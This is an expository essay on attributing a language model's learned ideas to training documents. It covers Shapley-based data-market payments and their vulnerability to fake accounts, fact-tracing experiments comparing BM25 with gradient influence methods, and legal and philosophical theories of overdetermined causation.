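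A supplier provably gains nothing from using false accounts if those accounts leave the clusters and their standard versions unchanged and the supplier's total share of each cluster stays the same.

The second condition is hard to meet when the suppliers are anonymous. If A and B have identical data, the market puts all their listings in one cluster worth 1. If it divides this equally among accounts, A gets 1/2 with one account and 2/3 with two, which is the original problem again. Preventing this requires knowing that two of the accounts belong to the same person.

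Burnat and Davidson tested the method on an artificial classification task with eight suppliers. The table shows the cheating supplier's total payment divided by what it would have earned honestly, averaged over 50 runs.

| What the supplier does | Shapley for accounts | Banzhaf for accounts | Shapley, merging similar data | Shapley, merging by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits its data among three accounts | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
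| Spreads copies over several accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Merging similar data makes copying unprofitable, but it doesn't stop a supplier from profiting by splitting its data across several accounts, because those accounts hold different examples. A looser standard of similarity can make splitting more profitable. In one test, it raised the cheater's gain from 1.60 to 1.84 because the market merged data from independent suppliers and gave the cheater several shares of the merged payment.

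The right similarity threshold also varies between kinds of data. On a scale where 1 means identical, a threshold of 0.95 stopped suppliers from earning extra money with near-copies of photographs. With news articles, suppliers who made near-copies still gained 78% at that threshold, and it had to be lowered to 0.90 to stop them. Burnat and Davidson made the near-copies by adding random noise to the numerical features of each photograph or article. They did not reword the articles, so the results do not show whether the method would detect a paraphrase.

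### Whether redundant suppliers should be paid

All these proposals try to stop suppliers from earning money with data that adds nothing. One could also object to paying honest suppliers for redundant data. When A and B hold identical data, the buyer could drop either one without loss, yet the Shapley value pays both. With a hundred interchangeable documents, 99% of the money goes to documents the buyer could have done without. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* criticises the Shapley value for this when the redundant contributors are AI models.

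Competition supports the objection. If A and B bargained with the buyer separately, each would try to undercut the other, and the price would probably fall to almost nothing. Leave-one-out leads to the same result, because a buyer who already has A's data has little reason to pay much for B's.

Agarwal and colleagues reply that the sellers' data may have great predictive value collectively, so a rule that gives both sellers nothing undervalues it. In their market, the buyer pays for the improvement before the sellers receive their shares. If neither seller gets any of this money, it stays with the market, which did not collect the data. Sellers who expected this might supply no data. A buyer who saw both sellers valued at zero and dropped them would lose the whole value of the data.

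The objection and the reply are both correct because they apply to different decisions. Leave-one-out is the right guide for deciding whether to buy another copy or keep paying for one, but it can't determine how to divide money that the data has already earned. The Shapley value can, but its equal division depends on the symmetry axiom, and a market operator could reasonably prefer another rule, such as paying whoever supplied the data first.

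### A hundred independent authors

Suppose a hundred people, each a separate supplier, independently discover and write about the fact that bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator. If any one of their documents is enough to teach a model the idea, then under the Shapley value each author receives 1/100 of the payment for it.

A market that was fully robust to copying, but did not check who owned each document, could pay each author at most 1/2⁹⁹, which is practically nothing. Burnat and Davidson note that identical data submitted by two accounts looks the same whether it comes from one supplier or two. A rule that uses only the submissions must therefore treat a hundred honest authors the same as one person who submitted a hundred copies.

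Independent authors rarely write identical texts, so differences in wording can help the market distinguish their work from copies. A penalty for similar meaning will reduce payments to independent authors who agree. Penalising similar wording instead avoids this problem, but a cheat can evade the penalty by paraphrasing a copied text.

Verifying identities solves part of the problem. The market can then put the hundred authors' documents in one cluster and give each author 1/100 of the payment, however many copies he or she submits. The authors lose some privacy, and the market still needs a way to exclude people who copied someone else.

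Putting independent authors in one cluster also affects how much they receive as a group. Suppose the bread documents are useless without English, which the model learns entirely from another supplier, C. The model then needs C's data and at least one bread document. If each author is a separate player, C gets the credit in every ordering except those where it comes before all hundred authors, so its Shapley value is 100/101. The authors share the remaining 1/101, or about 0.0001 each. If the authors instead count as one player, C receives 1/2 and each author receives 0.005, about 50 times as much as before.

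The first calculation treats the authors as competitors whom the developer could easily replace, while the second treats them as if they had agreed to sell together. The Shapley axioms don't determine which is right, because they apply only after someone has decided who the players are. Independent authors have not agreed to sell together, which is a reason to count them separately. But then the authors as a group earn less whenever another person discovers the same thing.

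Merging documents because they share one idea can also discard their other ideas. A baker's notes may give the usual advice about refrigerators along with a method for reviving stale rolls that appears nowhere else. If the market keeps only a newspaper column to represent the cluster, the baker will get no credit for the method, and a model trained on the merged data won't learn it. One of Burnat and Davidson's options avoids this by keeping every document in a cluster and limiting the cluster's total weight in training. A market could also divide documents into separate claims, but someone would have to decide where each claim begins and ends.

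Records of where data came from would help a market pay more for originals than for copies. Burnat and Davidson say that a priority-aware version of the Shapley value, which uses such records, is appropriate when the records are reliable. When authors write independently, however, none of their documents is the original. The market could pay whoever published first, but the model may have learned just as much from the other ninety-nine authors.

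It is also hard to establish that an author wrote independently. A blogger who has read the newspaper column and a baker who has not may write almost the same sentence, and the two sentences may have the same effect on the model. A market that pays the baker but not the blogger needs evidence of how each came to write the sentence, and neither the texts nor the trained model is likely to provide it.

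## Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

Researchers who tested language models found that the documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most change the model's answer. Searching the training data for texts that state an idea, though the natural method, can therefore miss documents that taught the model that idea. People need to find those documents before they can pay for the idea in a market or remove it from a model.

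### Tracing facts to sentences

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, introduced fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that taught a language model a particular fact. To compare methods, they needed facts with known sources. They fine-tuned mT5 on sentences from Wikipedia and tested the methods on facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The model had presumably learned these facts from the sentences that stated them, so the researchers counted those sentences as the correct sources.

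The main measure was mean reciprocal rank. A method scores 1 for a fact if a correct source comes first in its ranking, 1/2 if the highest correct source comes second, 1/10 if it comes tenth, and so on. BM25, which measures word overlap and doesn't use the model, averaged 0.78. TracIn, the gradient-tracing method, averaged at most 0.62.

With invented facts, the order was reversed, and TracIn scored 1.00 to BM25's 0.88. The researchers made up 5,000 numbered entities and wrote their names in several ways ("entity-4", "IV-entity") to reduce word overlap. Akyürek and colleagues suggest two reasons why gradients do worse on real facts. The model may already have known the fact, which leaves little to learn from the sentence, or it may have read many similar sentences in pretraining, so each has only a weak influence. Both reasons involve redundancy, but the invented facts also had more varied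 wording, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reversal is due to redundancy.

These tests also made the search easy, because each method had to rank only a few hundred candidates per fact. In a later attempt, TRAK, another gradient method, scored 0.401 with about 300 wrong candidates per fact, but only 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences.

### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

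Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) reported that result in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They then searched all the training data of an eight-billion-parameter model, which they had trained on two passes through the English part of C4 (160 billion tokens in 365 million passages). They wrote their 5,415 test facts as prompts to complete, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". The number of passages that mentioned both names in a fact (here, the college and the country) ranged from fewer than ten to hundreds of thousands.

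Their own influence method, TrackStar, calculates a gradient for each passage and each test fact. It corrects for parameters whose gradients are usually large, compresses the result to 65,536 numbers, and reduces the components that all the test prompts have in common. It then scales every gradient to the same length. If ĝ is the gradient after these steps, the score of passage z for fact y is

score(z, y) = ĝ_z · ĝ_y.

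The scaling is important because long passages tend to have large gradients. In a simpler version of the method, leaving out the scaling cut the mean reciprocal rank from 0.252 to 0.003.

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, which matches texts by numerical summaries of their meaning. They ran two tests on the passages each method found. To decide whether a passage stated the fact, they used another language model, which was wrong about 11% to 13% of the time in a manual check. To measure a passage's influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on that passage alone and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The last column of the table averages this rise over the top ten passages for each fact.

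| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 was far better at finding passages that state a fact, but training on the passages TrackStar found raised the probability of the answer 2.5 times as much as training on BM25's.

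A second search covered the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, where annotations identify which sentences state each fact. Training on the annotated sentences raised the probability by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar retrieved. Poor statements of the facts are therefore unlikely to explain BM25's result.

### What the influential passages contain

For moderately common facts, with 100 to 1,000 passages that mention both names, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. About another 40% contained at least part of one of the names. Many of the passages that did not state the fact had a recognisable connection to it:

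- Some share a name. The model correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top passage is a biography of Alemayehu Mariam, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia, and the second is a comment on a song with both "Alemayehu" and "Addis Ababa" in its title.
- Others share a relation. For the fact that Disneyland takes its name from Walt Disney, the top passage explains that Gerlaw City takes its name from Robert Gerlaw.
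- A few supply a premise. For a man's native language, Dutch, the top passage gives his birthplace as Amsterdam.

Some passages are just noise. For the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, TrackStar's first choice advertises a podcast about comics.

Chang and colleagues suggest that many of these passages reinforce general associations in the model, such as between certain names and countries. If so, the model might have produced "Addis Ababa" from those associations without learning where this man died. A page that stated the place of death would then support the answer without being its source, even if it were the only such page in the corpus.

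This explanation comes from reading the passages. Matlin and colleagues warn that an understandable pattern in high-scoring data may not be what the model depends on. One could test the explanation by removing the passages that link the name Alemayehu with Ethiopia, retraining the model, and checking whether it still answers correctly.

Wrong answers are even harder to trace to a statement. The model got 1,592 of the test facts wrong, and for 28.5% of these, TrackStar's top ten passages included one that stated the model's answer. Many of those answers were defensible. For instance, the model gave "actor" for Ricky Gervais when the expected answer was "comedian". For most of the other wrong answers, the top passages matched only part of the question or answer. When the model gave English as the language of *Présent*, which is in French, the third passage repeatedly stated that an entry was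 "only available in" various languages, including English. Many wrong answers probably have no source that states them.

### What one extra training step measures

The extra step measures how the finished model responds to a passage it has already been trained on twice. In Wei and colleagues' terms, this is the passage's sensitivity, not its contribution to the original training. Chang and colleagues chose this test because it would have been impractical to retrain an eight-billion-parameter model separately with each passage left out.

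TrackStar also had an advantage in this test, because its score approximates the effect of a small training step on a passage, and the test consists of taking such a step. BM25 does not use the model, so its loss is unsurprising. It is more informative that many of the passages with large effects do not state the fact.

A single passage probably had a much smaller effect on the model in pretraining, where each step used 1,024 sequences, than it did when it was the only passage in a step.

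The figures fit the idea that documents have diminishing returns. A training step on the annotated Wikipedia sentences raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.32 points when the model already answered correctly, and by 1.10 points when it answered incorrectly. A search for passages with large effects on the finished model will therefore tend to miss statements of well-known facts. Chang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the top results for the most common facts included fewer passages that stated them, though errors in the test set also contributed.

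TrackStar ranked sentences that state a fact higher for larger models and for later stages of training, which suggests that more capable models rely more on such sentences. The largest model in the experiment is small by present standards, so the gap between the text that states a fact and the text that most influences a model may well be narrower in today's models.

Neither kind of search is reliable when a fact appears in many wordings. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers paraphrased the queries, and that it sometimes retrieved text that contradicted the queries. TracIn missed training examples that supported a fact but presented it in a different form. If a hundred authors explain in their own words why bread goes stale, both methods may find only the explanations phrased like the question.

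### Invented articles with misleading near-matches

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a test that makes wording a poor guide. They had three language models write encyclopedia articles about people, places and concepts that do not exist, then removed near-duplicates and any title that seemed to refer to something real. The resulting collection, FakeWiki, has 3,537 articles. Each comes with five questions that have answers of at most five words. The researchers then produced three kinds of variant:

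- Paraphrases keep an article's facts and change its wording and structure.
- Retro-generated documents hide the answers to the five questions inside an article on an unrelated invented topic.
- Anti-documents keep the topic, the name and most of the wording, but delete or change the facts needed to answer the questions.

They trained nine open models, with one to eight billion parameters, on the articles and variants for three epochs and then asked them the questions. Each attribution method ranked the documents for a given model response. It scored a hit if its top ten included the original article, a paraphrase or a retro-generated document, but anti-documents did not count as hits.

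Eleven of the methods are standard forms of text matching. A twelfth, SteerFuse, compares the answer with the model's internal activity as the model reads each document, and combines the result with text similarity. The last, ScoringModel, is a small neural network that learns to match responses with the documents that support them and to reject anti-documents. Li and colleagues trained it on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest. They also disguised the questions in four ways. The table gives the percentage of hits, averaged over the nine models.

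| Form of the question | Best text matching | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Key words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Set inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The first column favors text matching because it uses the best of the eleven methods for each model and form of question. But it excludes BM25, which beat every other method at finding passages in C4 that state a fact. ScoringModel needs training examples with known sources, which nobody has for an ordinary pretraining corpus. Even when every fact was invented, it found a correct document in its top ten for fewer than one in five indirect questions.

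These scores measure how well a method finds supporting documents. The researchers didn't retrain any model without an article to see whether its answer changed, and they say that a high rank is not "a definitive causal claim about model training or generation". A method could do well on plain questions just by matching the question and answer to the right article. On these, the version of ScoringModel that used only the text of the question and answer did best. About 96% of what SteerFuse gained by combining its two signals came from text similarity. The model's internal activity helped most when the disguise replaced the question's key words.

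### When a real fact has one source

FakeWiki has a correct answer for each question because the researchers invented the facts and put all the facts for a given question in one article. Nobody else had written about these facts, so the models could not have been trained on them before.

Even so, the models did not learn each fact from a single document. They trained on the original article, at least one paraphrase and a retro-generated document, and the scoring accepts any of these versions. But in FakeWiki all the versions of a fact derive from a single article, and the researchers recorded which versions came from it.

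A fact in real text comes close to having one source if it is rare, specific and recent. It is rare if only one document states it or all the others copied it from that document. It is specific if the model could not easily guess it or deduce it from other facts. A model could not easily guess the lot number in a recall notice, but it could guess the city where a man with an Ethiopian name died, even if only one page gives it. Recency helps because nobody could have reported an event before it happened, and few people have time to repeat the report before a developer collects the training data. In the experiment with 400 models, a few news stories had one or two strong influences, and such stories are the most likely to meet these conditions.

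Chang, Park and colleagues' results on forgetting suggest that a model is least likely to retain a fact it encounters only once in training. The model may therefore never learn many of the facts that have a single source in the corpus, though larger models should retain more of them.

When a suspected source meets these conditions, leave-one-out influence is the right measure. If the model learned the fact from that document alone, removing it should have an effect large enough to detect in a few runs.

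### Adding more documents

Suppose that one page teaches a fact well, so that it takes v from 0 to 0.6, and that each independent restatement closes the same 60% of the gap that remains. With n documents, deleting the original lowers v by

0.6 × 0.4ⁿ⁻¹.

The table compares this with the bread example, in which each document closes only 5% of the gap.

| Documents that state the fact | Effect of deleting the original if each closes 60% | Effect of deleting the original if each closes 5% |
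|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.240 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.096 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.032 |

The better a single document teaches a fact, the fewer restatements it takes to make that document dispensable. With a 60% effect, one restatement removes more than half of the original's influence, and four remove about 97%. With a 5% effect, the influence falls slowly, but it was small to begin with, since the original raised v by only 0.05 when it was alone. A fact can therefore have a strong single source only when very few other documents restate it.

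Real documents won't follow either column exactly. Even the near-duplicates in Meeus and colleagues' experiment were imperfect substitutes. Independent restatements share less wording, so they may be even weaker substitutes for one another, at least if we measure the probability of a particular sentence.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tunes a language model on invented facts and varies how many documents express each one. Each document uses different wording and examples. The training set can also include more competing facts, or texts that contain misleading words. An attribution method counts as reliable if it scores every document that expresses a fact above all the others in the training set.

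This tests whether a method can still find every document in the group as the group grows. But a method could rank all ten documents about a fact correctly even if deleting any one of them would leave the model's answer unchanged. Measuring how quickly a fact stops depending on a single document would require retraining without one document at each group size. Fine-tuning on a small dataset makes that practical.

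### Checking a claim and investigating a model

Someone who wants to know whether bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator needs a trustworthy document that says so. It doesn't matter whether the model learned from it. BM25 or a similar search is a sensible way to find one. Redundancy helps, because any good document will do and several independent ones are stronger evidence than one. Forty copies of the same newspaper column add little, however, since they could all repeat the same mistake.

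Redundancy also affects how researchers should score a checker's tools. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) studies questions about long documents, such as financial reports, where the same figure may appear in several tables and in the text. A test that accepts only one location marks a correct citation of another as an error. The paper also distinguishes two questions: whether the answer changes when every instance of the fact is missing, and which instance the model read. These experiments concern a document the model reads while answering, but the same distinction applies to training data.

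An investigator who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to find the documents that cause it. If the model infers from people's names that they died in Ethiopia, deleting the few pages that state where they died will probably not stop it. A search for documents that state the fact would find those pages, while an influence method might find the texts that link the names to the country. The investigator would still have to remove those texts and retrain the model to confirm that they contributed to the behaviour.

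*Concept Influence* takes this approach. It argues that measuring influence on a single output favours training examples with similar wording, so it measures influence on a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". The paper applies this method to fine-tuning datasets in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice. Retraining without the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait, which is evidence that those examples caused the behaviour as a group. Comparing texts could not have provided this evidence.

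A writer who believes that a model learned an idea from her article has to show both that the article states the idea and that training on it changed the model's output about that idea. She can use a text search to show the first. If the idea is an invented fact that appears only in her article, a single comparison with a model retrained without the article might be enough to show the second. If a hundred other writers have explained the same idea, the search will find their articles too, and the model would probably give the same explanation without hers.

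## Whether the question has one answer

One or more of a hundred articles may have caused a model to give an explanation, even if the model would give the same explanation with any one of them removed. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about events that had several causes, each sufficient on its own, and their theories disagree about what to count as a cause in such cases.

### Two fires and one house

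Suppose two fires reach a house at the same moment, and either alone would have burned it down. Under the but-for test, a standard test in law, something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Neither fire passes the test, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway, even though nothing else burned it. Leave-one-out influence is a numerical version of the but-for test, and it gives redundant documents a score of zero for the same reason.

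Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, distinguishes two kinds of cases in which the but-for test fails. In overdetermination, the causes have equal status, like the two fires. In preemption, only one candidate cause produces the effect, and the other is an unused backup.

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on the but-for idea. In the theory's simple form, neither fire causes the destruction but the two together do, because the house would have survived if neither had burned. Schaffer reports that Lewis found the intuitive verdict unclear and accepted this answer on theoretical grounds. But an extension Lewis proposed in 1986 leads to the opposite answer. It counts a process as causal if the great majority of processes exactly like it, in other surroundings, pass the but-for test or form a chain of steps that each pass it. Most fires like these burn down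 houses that would otherwise have survived, so each fire is a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), over forty years of debate have cast doubt on any simple analysis of this kind.

The legal scholar Richard Wright favoured a test called NESS, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The first fire, together with background conditions such as oxygen and dry timber, is enough to burn the house, and those conditions would not be enough without it. The first fire is therefore a cause, and so is the second. The philosopher J. L. Mackie was stricter and required a cause to belong to every minimal sufficient set that actually occurs. Each fire belongs to only one, so neither is a cause by itself.

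The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl describe a situation with variables and equations. For the house, let A be 1 if the first fire occurs and 0 if it doesn't, let B be the same for the second fire, and let H = max(A, B) be 1 if the house burns. Their original definition lets us change other facts before applying the but-for test. If we set B to 0, the house burns only if A is 1, so the first fire is a cause, and by symmetry the second is too. *Causes and Explanations* (2013), a version of the paper that introduced the definition, gives the example of two arsonists, either of whose matches could burn down a forest.

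Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows fewer changes, letting us hold other facts as they actually were but not alter them. Since the second fire did occur, changing A alone never saves the house. Changing A and B together does, so the cause is the pair of fires, and each fire is only part of a cause. If both fires had been needed to burn the house, each would be a cause by itself under either definition. Halpern sees arguable advantages in both definitions. The original lets us call each fire a cause, while the modified one distinguishes a case in which either fire was enough from one in which both were needed. He knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

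Schaffer argues that each overdetermining cause is a cause in its own right, because it does everything we expect of a cause. His main example is two rocks that hit a window together. If we know that one rock is on its way, we can predict that the window will break, and that rock explains why it broke. Throwing it harder or sooner would change how or when the window broke, and a judge would still hold the thrower responsible even though someone else threw a rock too.

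Only part of this argument carries over to documents. If we know that a model trained on a clear article about bread, we can predict that it has the article's idea, whatever else it trained on. But rewriting one of a hundred such articles would hardly change the model's answers, so a single article is a much weaker means of control than a rock.

### When one cause acts first

In a standard example of preemption, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. Yet most people would call her throw the cause and his a backup.

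Halpern gets this result by adding variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle would still break without it, whichever facts we hold fixed. Without the extra variables, the two throws would be interchangeable, like the fires, so the verdict depends on how much detail the description includes.

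A rule that divides responsibility without such details can miss preemption. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe a bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, because the bank would have rejected a man with her credit score and a woman with good credit. SHAP, a popular method that applies the Shapley value to a predictor's inputs, tends to divide responsibility about equally between the two. But the bank never looked at her credit. If we hold fixed that she did not fail a credit check, changing her gender would have got her the loan, so her gender was the cause.

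Preemption in training would be clear if a model learned an idea completely from one document and did not change when trained on the others. If the later documents' lack of effect is held fixed, the model would not have the idea without the first document. In the bread example with diminishing returns, however, even the last document adds something, so none is an unused backup.

*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) proposes treating a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence of preemption. For documents, this evidence would have to come from a record of the training run. Without such a record, we should presume that redundant documents overdetermine the idea.

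### From fires to documents

Suppose a hundred documents convey an idea, and any one of them is enough for a model to learn it. None of them is a cause under the but-for test. Each of the hundred is a cause under Wright's test and under the original Halpern-Pearl definition. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the only cause is all hundred documents together.

Despite their different numbers, these theories can agree on which documents are relevant but disagree about whether each is a cause by itself. If the only variables are the documents and the outcome, the causes under the modified definition are the minimal removal sets, meaning those that contain no smaller removal set. Wright's test uses minimal sufficient sets. If each document is also either present or absent, and none weakens the idea, a document belongs to a minimal removal set exactly when it belongs to a minimal sufficient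 set.

This agreement ends in a poisoning case from Dyrkolbotn, in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a whole one. Jane's half is not a necessary part of any sufficient set, so under Wright's test she did not cause his death. Under the modified definition, she is not even part of a cause. The original definition does count her as a cause, because Julie could have given only half a dose, and Jane's half would then have been necessary. Similarly, if a newspaper column fully explains why bread goes stale and another text gives only the temperature of a refrigerator, whether the second text is a cause may depend on whether we consider a version of the column without the temperature.

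Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. Let k be the smallest number of other facts one would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular cause. The degree of responsibility of that cause is

1 / (k + 1).

If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, so each voter on the winning side has a degree of responsibility of 1.

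In the example where a model needs three of five documents, any given document becomes decisive only after two others are deleted. Its degree of responsibility is therefore 1/3, while its Shapley value is 1/5. The table compares the two measures at every threshold.

| Documents needed, out of five | Degree of responsibility, each | Sum of the five degrees | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|
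| 1 | 1/5 | 1.00 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.25 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.50 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.00 | 1/5 |

In these examples, a document's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest removal set that contains it. A degree of 1/3 means that the model would still have the idea if any two documents were removed from its training data, which the Shapley value doesn't show. But the degrees usually add up to more than the whole effect, so unlike Shapley values, they can't be used as shares of it.

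The measures can also differ on whether one document matters more than another. In the earlier example of a newspaper column that was enough alone and two texts that were enough only together, the column had four times the Shapley value of either text. But all three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because each becomes decisive once a suitable one of the other two is deleted.

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their measure gives a degree of 1 both to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each winning voter in a 100–99 election. The winning voters in the second election may feel that responsibility is more widely shared. Chockler and Halpern mention work on a definition based on the Shapley value that would distinguish these cases, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their own. Like Halpern in his later paper, they judge a definition by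 its usefulness and do not claim that it is right.

### The argument against a unique answer

These disagreements support an argument that, for a redundant idea, the question "where did this idea come from?" has no single correct answer.

1. To answer the question, one has to choose a unit, a target, a counterfactual and a rule for dividing credit. The unit is whatever can count as a source, such as a sentence, a document or an author. The target is the fact about the model that one wants to explain. The counterfactual is the alternative with which one compares what actually happened.
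2. When an idea is redundant, reasonable choices lead to different answers.
3. Nothing in the bare question determines which choices to make.
4. The bare question therefore has no unique answer.

Most of the evidence so far bears on step 2, and each of the four choices can change the answer.

The choice of unit matters because even a single source can contain redundancy. Schaffer points out that when one big rock breaks a window, the two halves of the rock are overdetermining causes. Similarly, the only article in a corpus that explains how to store bread might give the advice in its headline and again in its last paragraph. Deleting the article would then remove the idea, but deleting either sentence alone would not, so the article has a large influence even though each sentence has almost none.

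A document that is redundant for one target can be necessary for another. In the bread example with diminishing returns, a hundred documents raise v to 0.9941, and the target could be to explain why v is at least some chosen level.

| Target | Documents needed | Size of the smallest removal set | Degree of responsibility, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| v is at least 0.5 | 14 | 87 | 0.011 |
| v is at least 0.9 | 45 | 56 | 0.018 |
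| v is at least 0.99 | 90 | 11 | 0.091 |
| v is at least 0.994 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The model and its training data are the same in every row, but the result depends on the target. Every document passes the but-for test for the last target, whereas for the first, one could delete any 86 of them without losing the idea.

The philosopher Martin Bunzl argued that overdetermination is impossible. Two rocks break a window in a slightly different way from one rock, so each is necessary for the exact breakage that occurred. Schaffer objects that if we describe events this precisely, too many things become causes. A dog howling in the distance, for example, makes a tiny difference to exactly how a murder happens. The exact parameters of a language model likewise depend on practically every document in the corpus. Defining the target this precisely would therefore make each of the hundred documents a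 cause of the model's advice about bread, but it would also make a cricket report a cause.

The choice of counterfactual is just as open. One can compare the full corpus with one that lacks a single document, lacks the whole group, or contains a random half of the documents. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes restricting such alternatives as a big part of the challenge of defining causation.

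An example from Halpern shows how much the result can depend on the choice of variables. Lightning and a dropped match each suffice to start a forest fire. He adds a variable that is 1 if the match was dropped and there was no lightning, and rewrites the equation so that the forest burns if there was lightning or if this variable is 1. Since lightning did strike, the variable is 0. If it is held at 0, the forest would not have burned without the lightning, so the lightning is a cause and the match is no longer even part of a cause. Halpern defends this result by arguing that anyone who describes the fire this way cares only about whether the lightning was responsible. One could likewise make a newspaper column the sole cause of a model's idea by adding a variable for whether the model learned the idea from other documents in the column's absence. Using a matching variable for the blog post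 instead would make the post the sole cause.

Finally, the rule for dividing credit can change a document's score even when the other choices stay the same. In the three-out-of-five example, a document scores 0 under leave-one-out influence and 0.375 under the Banzhaf value, with the Shapley value and the degree of responsibility in between. Other rules give the analyst more discretion. For example, the method from Urbaniak and colleagues averages over many possible sets of altered and fixed facts, using weights the analyst chooses.

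If only one document conveys the idea and it teaches the idea fully, all four of these measures equal 1. All the theories of causation also agree that the document is a cause, and Halpern proves that a but-for cause is a cause under every version of his definition. People who ask where an idea came from often have a case like this in mind, which may be why they expect one answer.

Finding the correct theory of causation would not be enough to reject step 3, because it would not settle the other choices. If Schaffer is right, an idea that any one of a hundred documents could have taught has at least a hundred causes, whereas on the collective view it has one cause, which is a set of documents. Neither theory determines whether the units should be documents or sentences, or how high v must be.

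Philosophers are also not close to agreeing on one theory of causation. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even sophisticated counterfactual accounts fail on some of the standard cases. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a single causal relation, because events can be connected in many ways. Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, argues that it is sometimes indeterminate whether one thing caused another, and applies this to overdetermination. His view is more radical than the one here, which is that the question has a definite answer once someone has made the four choices.

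### Choosing by axiom, by group or by order

The Shapley value is the only credit rule that satisfies its four axioms, so anyone who accepts those axioms has only one way to divide a given effect among given documents. That person still has to choose the unit, the target and the counterfactual. Accepting the symmetry axiom also means giving an original no more credit than a copy with the same effect.

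The reply also assumes that the question is about shares. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, observe that Shapley-based attributions measure marginal contributions and do not identify the causes of a particular event. Shapley values that give each of a hundred documents 1/100 of the credit do not single out a source.

It may seem better to call the whole group of documents the unique source. When any one document is enough to produce the idea, the modified definition supports this, because it counts only the complete group as a cause. Retraining without the group can also confirm that the model depends on those documents for the idea, given the rest of the corpus.

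But when the model needs more than one document, the group is no longer the cause. If the model needs three out of five, the modified definition gives ten causes of three documents each. The full group of five is not one of them, because a cause cannot contain unnecessary members. Halpern describes the same pattern in an election won by 17 votes to 2, where any eight of the winning voters are a cause of the victory. For the bread documents, if the target is that v is at least 0.5, there are about seven quadrillion causes of 87 documents each.

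Without the requirement that a cause be minimal, larger groups would also qualify. For example, removing the bread documents and a thousand cricket reports would eliminate the idea. The group is the unique source only if we define it in advance as all and only the documents that convey the idea. Readers would disagree about which documents those are when people express the idea in many wordings or when it follows from other facts.

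One could instead check the record of the actual training run, which may show which document changed the model. This works in cases of real preemption, where the model learned the idea completely from one document and never forgot it. That document is then a much better candidate for the source than documents that changed nothing.

When a model learns an idea gradually, reading order does not single out one document as the source. In the bread example, the first document makes the largest difference, but the fourteenth takes v past one half. If the model partly forgets the idea between readings, the documents it read last may have done the most to maintain it. The answer depends on whether "source" means the document that began the process, the one that reached a threshold or the one that preserved the result. The reply also applies only to a single training run, since another shuffle would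 give these roles to other documents.

### Deleting a document and never having written it

On the view that gives the most weight to authorship, the source of an idea is its first author, because the copies would not exist without the original. If forty newspaper sites copied a column, the columnist is the source, even if deleting the original page would leave the model unchanged.

This reply uses a different counterfactual from the ones that attribution methods use. Deleting the column from the corpus leaves its copies in place, but if the author had never written it, neither the copies nor the paraphrases by its readers would exist. So a document can have almost no leave-one-out influence even though the model would not have the idea if the document had never been written.

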